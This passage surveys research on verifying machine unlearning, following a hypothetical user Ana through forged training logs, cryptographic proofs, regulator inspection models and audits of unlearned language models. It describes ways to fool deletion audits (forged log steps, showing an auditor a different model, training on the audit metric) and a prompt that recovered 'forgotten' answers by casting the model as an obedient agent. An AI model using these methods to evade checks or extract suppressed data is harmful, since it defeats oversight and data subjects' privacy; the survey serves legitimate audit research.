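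Each training step depends on the average correction from a batch of items, and different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose the company's log records the parameters before and after every step, together with the batch used. After Ana's request, the company looks up each step that used one of her posts and searches for a replacement batch without her posts that gives nearly the same correction. It then writes the replacement into the log and leaves the model untouched. A verifier who replays the log accepts step *t* if

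$$d\big(w_{t+1},\, g(w_t, \tilde{x}_t)\big) \le \tau$$

where *w<sub>t</sub>* and *w<sub>t+1</sub>* are the recorded parameters, *x̃<sub>t</sub>* is the replacement batch, *g* is the training rule, *d* measures distance and τ is the permitted error. Every step passes, and the log appears to document a model that never used Ana's posts.

Training logs were originally proposed as evidence of model ownership. They work better for that purpose than for proving deletion because a thief who steals a finished model would have to invent the entire log. A company that wants to avoid unlearning already has a genuine log and needs to change only a few steps.

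Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutions exist under realistic assumptions and report producing them for standard models and datasets. They conclude that forgetting can only be defined at the level of the algorithm, and that this invalidates existing approximate methods. The second conclusion is too broad if it covers certified removal, whose bound applies to the algorithm and still holds. Thudi and colleagues themselves say that certified methods give rigorous guarantees but need a separate check that the company used the certified algorithm.

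How easily a company could forge a log in practice depends on τ, the error the verifier permits. Some error is unavoidable because different hardware gives slightly different results for the same calculation. Thudi and colleagues don't settle how large τ should be, and they acknowledge that a forgery that passes one verification scheme may fail another. Their argument therefore shows that a plausible log isn't proof, but not that every scheme is easy to fool. Forgery should also be harder for items with few close substitutes, which may include Ana's post about a rare seizure but probably not her gardening posts.

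### Proofs of procedure

The forger in this argument rewrites the log after the deletion request. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by requiring the company to commit to its data with short, published cryptographic fingerprints and to prove each change to the model with a SNARK when the change is made. A SNARK is a short proof that someone ran a specified computation correctly, and checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation.

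When data enter the training set, the company proves that it trained the model on that set with an agreed procedure. After Ana's request, it proves that it updated the model with an agreed unlearning procedure and that her record is absent from the new training set. It must also prove every later update, so that it cannot put her record back unnoticed. Ana has to trust only the cryptographic assumptions behind the proofs, not the company's account of these steps.

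The proof shows only that the company followed the agreed procedure, so what Ana learns depends on that procedure. If the company retrains from scratch, she learns that her record did not contribute to the new model. The protocol also supports amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the corrections recorded from her data but leaves their effect on later corrections. In that case, a valid proof would show that the company followed the procedure, even though the removal was incomplete. If the proof were combined with certified removal, the certificate would limit what the procedure leaves behind, and the proof would show that the company ran it.

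Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented the protocol for linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks on small classification tasks. They found that proving the unlearning added little to the work of proving the training. This helps only a little with a language model, because the provider would first have to prove a training run with billions of parameters.

Trusted hardware avoids much of the cryptographic work. The company runs the procedure in a protected part of a processor that its own staff cannot tamper with, and the processor signs a statement of which code it ran on which data. Users then have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack. The protected memory is also limited. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng et al., 2022) takes this approach. It also describes how a provider could show the auditor one model and serve customers another, so the evidence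 has to be tied to the model customers use.

Neither kind of proof covers data that the company never declared. The company may hold another copy of Ana's posts in a separate dataset, or may have used them to train a model outside the protocol. Eisenhofer and colleagues also exclude the case where a company re-adds a deleted item under a new identifier, for instance through a fake user. A public register of added data could reveal the match, but another person may have legitimately submitted the same text, for example by quoting one of Ana's posts in full on the forum.

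### When a regulator should inspect

Even good evidence of deletion has little effect if nobody demands it. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models how often a regulator should inspect providers and how thoroughly they would then unlearn the requested data.

The provider chooses epsilon. A smaller value means stricter unlearning but a less accurate model, and the loss grows with the share of data it has to delete. The regulator chooses a number of inspections, *m*, each at cost *c*, and imposes a fine *p* if any of them detects a violation. With *m* inspections, the chance of detection is 1 − e<sup>−*m*ε</sup>. If inspections are secret, the regulator's best choice for a given epsilon is

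$$m^* = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\!\left(\frac{p\,\epsilon}{c}\right)$$

as long as epsilon exceeds *c*/*p*, and otherwise zero. With a fine 20 times the cost of an inspection, the regulator would make about seven inspections at an epsilon of 0.1 and three at an epsilon of 1, where violations are easier to find.

This leads to what Lin and colleagues call an audit paradox. As deletion requests increase, the provider unlearns less strictly to protect its accuracy, which makes violations easier to detect. If fines are high and requests are numerous, the regulator can save money by inspecting less. Lin and colleagues find this consistent with China's 2025 rules, which reduced the frequency of some audits, though other explanations could fit equally well. They also find that higher fines improve compliance quickly at first but then have little further effect.

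Announcing the number of inspections in advance always gives the regulator a higher payoff than keeping it secret, but that payoff includes revenue from fines as well as compliance. If the regulator gives revenue enough weight, it announces fewer inspections, the provider unlearns less thoroughly and the regulator collects more in fines. Ana would then be worse off with the announcement, even though it is the more cost-effective policy in the model.

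The model also overstates how well the regulator's tests work. At an epsilon of 1, one inspection in the model catches a violation about 63% of the time. Under certified removal with a negligible delta, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch one at most 13.6% of the time. At that rate, three independent inspections would catch the provider about 35% of the time, compared with 95% in the model, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tests of the same machine-learning model may not be independent. Under the detection formula, a provider that complies can also be fined. In their simulations the required epsilon is 0.1, and a provider that met it exactly would still face a 50% chance of a fine from the seven inspections.

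## Audits of large language models after unlearning

Large language models are harder to check than the small classifiers used in most unlearning research. Auditors can rarely afford to train a reference model without the deleted data. The same fact may also appear in documents that nobody asked to delete, as Ana's epilepsy does in the newspaper interview. Because these models produce free text, they can also word the same answer in many ways or refuse a question they could have answered.

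### A benchmark with invented people

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of repeated facts by using invented people. The researchers used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. No earlier training data mentioned these authors, so the researchers control everything a model learns about them. They fine-tune a pretrained model (train it a little further) on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For the retrained reference, they fine-tune the same pretrained model on the remaining authors only. This takes far less computation than training from scratch and serves the same purpose, because the pretraining data contained nothing about the authors.

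For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark compares how likely the model finds wrong answers and a correct one:

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over five wrong answers } \hat a}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here *q* is the question, *ã* is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the exponents adjust for length. If the question is which genre an author writes in, *ã* might be a sentence with "historical fiction", and one *â* might be the same sentence with "romance". A model that remembers the author tends to have a low *R*. A statistical test compares the unlearned model's *R* values with the reference's, and its p-value is called the "forget quality". A p-value below 0.05 means the two models still differ detectably, while a high one means only that the test found no difference.

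Maini and colleagues tested four simple unlearning methods. None reached a forget-quality p-value of 0.05 when the task was to forget two authors. With larger forget sets, some models reached that threshold, but only after they had become unusable.

### Relearning tests

A model can pass a test of its outputs because it has lost the information or because it still has the information but no longer outputs it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal so that only the first case counts. Under their definition, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the model's parameters should not differ predictably from what they would have been after unlearning if the true year were 1949.

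Researchers have used a relearning test to estimate how much information remains in a model after unlearning. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, trained it again on four fifths of them, and then asked it about the rest. Knowing the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so any accuracy above guessing on the remaining fifth must come from information still in the model. They divided the accuracy on that fifth by the original model's accuracy after the same extra training.

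For facts that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned in pretraining, retraining on some of them restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on the others, for all three unlearning methods. For random birthdays taught by fine-tuning, the figure was below 35% for two of the three. That is close to no recovery, since the questions had four options and guessing alone would score about 25%. Deeb and Roger used only one fine-tuned dataset, but the contrast suggests that benchmarks like TOFU make unlearning look more durable than it would be for Ana's posts, which the company used in pretraining. If retraining doesn't recover the facts, that also doesn't prove they were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not bring back the others.

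In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that storing a model's parameters at lower numerical precision could restore much of the forgotten content without retraining. According to *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this happens because unlearning changes the parameters only slightly and the rounding erases the changes. Researchers have since designed methods to resist such attacks, and newer audits show that recovery varies greatly between unlearned models.

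### Forgotten names in the middle layers

Song and colleagues asked whether an auditor could predict recovery before anyone attempts it. Their audit, J-Access, looks inside the model for the names of forgotten TOFU authors when the model does not output them.

A language model computes its internal representations layer by layer, and only the last layer's representations are converted into scores for possible next tokens. The audit uses the Jacobian lens to get such scores from earlier layers. The researchers use ordinary text to estimate how a small change in an earlier layer's representation affects a much later layer on average. They multiply the earlier representation by this average effect and apply the model's usual conversion into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the earlier layer makes more likely, even if later layers suppress them.

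The auditor asks questions that point to a forgotten author without naming them, and keeps the ones for which the model does not output the name. A question counts as a hit if any part of the name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the middle-to-late layers and positions examined. A model that never trained on the author also produces some hits, so the score compares three hit rates on the same questions:

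$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}}$$

The score is 0 if the unlearned model's hit rate matches that of the retrained reference and 1 if it matches that of the original model. For example, if the hit rates are 10% for the reference, 60% for the original and 45% for the unlearned model, the score is 0.7.

The researchers audited 398 public models that other researchers had produced with eight unlearning methods. The hit rate was higher than the reference's for 85% of the models, and significantly higher for 73%. The median score was 0.69, which means the typical model had covered less than a third of the distance from the original to the reference. The collection includes models that fail the ordinary output tests, so these percentages are not estimates of how often a careful developer would fail. But many of the models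 that pass those tests also scored above the reference.

IdkNLL, which trains a model to give answers such as "I don't know", had a median score of 1.00, so the typical model had stopped stating the names, but the lens could still find them as easily as before. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to avoid the answers it is meant to forget, had a median of 0.00, and only 26% of NPO models scored significantly above the reference.

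### Predicting recovery

Song and colleagues then tested relearning in a selection of these models by fine-tuning them on some forgotten authors and asking about others. Models with higher audit scores needed fewer training steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Audit scores correlated less strongly with the number of answers recovered, at 0.35, but this correlation rose to 0.71 when the audit covered words from the answers as well as names. It was only 0.18 among models that had passed the output test, for which an auditor most needs a prediction.

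The audit could barely predict which facts would return. Its AUC for individual facts was 0.504, where guessing gives 0.5, and the best alternative, the probability that the model assigned to the answer before relearning, reached only 0.582. In Ana's case, the company might infer from a high score that its model would quickly relearn her posts, but not whether her diagnosis would return. The researchers suggest that unlearning often blocks a route that many facts share, so retraining on a few facts reopens it for the rest. This would explain why the risk is a property of the whole model, but they did not test the explanation directly.

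Another experiment used the audit score as a training target, adding a penalty during unlearning for names that the lens could find. The table shows the results next to those of other unlearned models. GradDiff reverses training on the forget set while continuing ordinary training on the retain set, and RMU disrupts the internal representations of the forgotten material. The depth score comes from a separate test that transfers internal activations between models, and values near 1 indicate deeper deletion. Recovery is the share of held-out answers that returned after relearning.

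| Model | Audit score | Depth score | Recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |

The penalty lowered the audit score and left the depth score almost unchanged, while recovery increased. The audit detected less of the knowledge, although the models had not lost it. The experiment used only three random seeds per setting, but it is a strong reason not to train a model on a measurement that will later serve as evidence.

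The deep GradDiff and RMU models are evidence that approximate unlearning can resist relearning. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain GradDiff's resistance, because the deep version scored 0.56 on a combined measure of usefulness, compared with 0.47 for the model with the strong penalty. There is no such figure for RMU. The audit shows that one method can give very different results depending on its settings, so an auditor has to test the particular model rather than rely on the method's reputation. However, all these models learned about the authors through fine-tuning, and the birthday experiment suggests that facts from pretraining would be harder to remove.

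### Other searches for residual knowledge

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure how much information the original and unlearned models share about which items belong to the forget set. Let *Y* be that yes-or-no label, and let *B* and *U* be the two models' internal representations of an item. The information that each model carries about *Y* has two parts:

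$$I(Y;B) = \text{unique to } B + \text{shared}, \qquad I(Y;U) = \text{unique to } U + \text{shared}$$

The information the two models share about the forget set is called residual knowledge. Estimating it involves training a simple classifier on each model's final layer to recognise forget-set items, while pushing the two classifiers to give the same predictions. The better the classifiers recognise these items while agreeing, the more information the models share. A high estimate is a warning that knowledge remains, but because the estimate is a lower bound, a low one does not rule this out.

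On the TOFU benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, residual knowledge, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no label, was 0.41 bits after plain reversed training, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for the retrained reference. Attacks, including fine-tuning, were more successful when residual knowledge was higher, and this measure predicted their success better than a membership test did.

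The ranking conflicts with that of Song and colleagues, whose RMU models had a median score of 0.88 and whose NPO models had a median of 0.00. The choice of settings may explain much of the conflict, since the deep RMU models scored 0.05. The audits also measure different things, because a classifier may recognise forgotten items in a model even when the lens cannot find the authors' names. Unlearning itself could make those items easier to recognise by disturbing their representations, and the classifiers cannot fully separate that disturbance from memory. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion about a method.

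In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to make an unlearned model give the forgotten answer. Using a method called activation perturbation, they add random noise to the part of a question that names the forgotten subject, such as "Harry Potter", and record how this changes the activations in each layer. They then add these differences back while the model generates its answer. They score the answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct wording it contains.

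The perturbation raised some unlearned models' scores much more than others'. On TOFU, a model that had unlearned ten authors with NPO scored 0.264 before the perturbation and 0.266 after it, far below the original model's 0.732. On questions about real public figures, the score of a Llama model unlearned by reversed training rose from 0.274 to 0.538, compared with 0.794 before unlearning. A simple instruction sometimes worked better than the perturbation. One model trained to refuse such questions scored 0.805, up from 0.456, when the prompt told it to play a completely obedient agent.

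Chen and colleagues suggest that unlearning worked better on TOFU because the methods had the exact questions and answers to remove, which a company would not have for a real person. However, they compared the unlearned models with the original model rather than with one retrained without the data, which might also have answered some questions about famous people. The score must also reflect something besides recovered knowledge, perhaps longer answers, because one unlearned model reached 0.941 under perturbation, above the original model's 0.794.

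### Certifying without a retrained reference

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built a setting to test methods for verifying unlearning. They taught invented facts to nine small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. They also made a retrained reference for each of the 45 cases by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten.

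A common test accepts an unlearned model if its outputs match the reference on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung tried new phrasings of the forgotten facts on models that had passed this test. On average, the loss was 2.82 nats lower than for facts that a model had never learned. A lower loss means that the model assigns the text a higher probability, so the gap is a sign of remaining knowledge. A gap of this size corresponds to a factor of about 17 in probability.

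One screen for unlearned models needs no retrained reference. It measures how much the model's loss on new phrasings of the forgotten facts has changed since before the model learned them, and compares this with the change on similar facts it never learned. The screen rejected the model that still had all the facts in 45 of 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44. But passing is weak evidence of forgetting, because only 28% of the 322 unlearned models that passed were equivalent to never having learned the facts, within the variation between retraining runs.

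A stricter certificate, with fixed limits on damage to other knowledge, was unusable because the retrained reference met all its conditions in only one of 45 cases. When the limits were reset using the references, 38 of 820 candidates passed, spread over 15 cases, and the certificate produced no result in the other 30. An auditor without a reference could not set those limits. A deliberate cheat also passed the full set of output tests in 12 cases. It lowered the scores of the answers that were supposed to be forgotten by a fixed amount but left the knowledge intact, so a relearning test would have exposed it immediately.

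Without the reference, an auditor cannot always identify a correctly unlearned model, even in principle, because this requires working out how well the reference would predict the forgotten facts. The auditor can do that if the facts are arbitrary, but not if a model may be able to infer them from the retain set. Inference may be possible in TOFU because its biographies follow predictable patterns. The reference's loss on the forgotten authors was only about 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 for new questions that no model had learned, so the screen rejected every candidate.

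Ana's case is difficult for the same reason. If the interview stays in the retain set, a correctly retrained model may predict her epilepsy easily, and the screen could reject that model. The screen also requires a version of the model from before it learned the forgotten data. If the company shuffled its million documents and trained on each once, the first of Ana's forty posts would come, on average, about 2% of the way through training, when the model was barely useful for comparison.

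### Building the evidence into the model

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, treat evidence of deletion as a requirement in its own right. They judge unlearning by four criteria: whether the model forgets the requested data, whether it keeps its other knowledge, whether outsiders can tell from its answers what it has unlearned, and whether the provider can show that it treated the requested data differently. They call the last one auditability and measure it with the gap between the two models' log-probabilities for an answer *y* to a question *x*:

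$$G(x,y) = \text{average over tokens of } \big[\log p_{\text{original}} - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}\big]$$

A method is auditable if this gap, or a similar measure, reliably separates the forget set from the retain set. None of the eleven methods tested on TOFU met all four criteria. NPO, for example, failed only the criterion of preserving other knowledge. A method that trained the model to prefer "I don't know" answers failed only because outsiders could recognise what the model had unlearned.

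The remedy has two stages. If an unlearning method leaves too small a gap between the original and unlearned models, the first stage trains the unlearned model further until the average gap on the forget set is about 6 nats, so that the original model assigns each token roughly 400 times the probability. This makes the forgotten items easier for outsiders to recognise, so the second stage hides the gap. The system drafts each answer with the original model and checks it with the unlearned model. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and tries again without the words that caused the rejection. On an 8-billion-parameter model that had to forget 20 authors, the average auditability score rose from 0.944 to 0.997, and the score for retained knowledge rose from 0.631 to 0.955. On a benchmark of news articles, where the forget and retain sets overlap more, the score for retained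 knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

The added gap is evidence that the company processed Ana's request, but poor evidence of deletion. It measures distance from the original model, not closeness to a retrained reference. The cheat that merely lowered the scores of forgotten answers would tend to produce a large gap too. The company also trains the model on the same statistic it then presents as proof. The penalty experiment by Song and colleagues used a different statistic, but it showed how such training can improve a score without removing the knowledge. None of the four criteria measures recovery after relearning.

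The second stage weakens the claim further because every answer comes from the original model. Ana's posts still influence the system as they did before her request, behind a more sophisticated filter. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained either model's parameters might use the gap to extract the data the company was supposed to delete, and they assume the company keeps both models secret. To repeat the audit later, the company would also have to keep a copy of Ana's forty posts.
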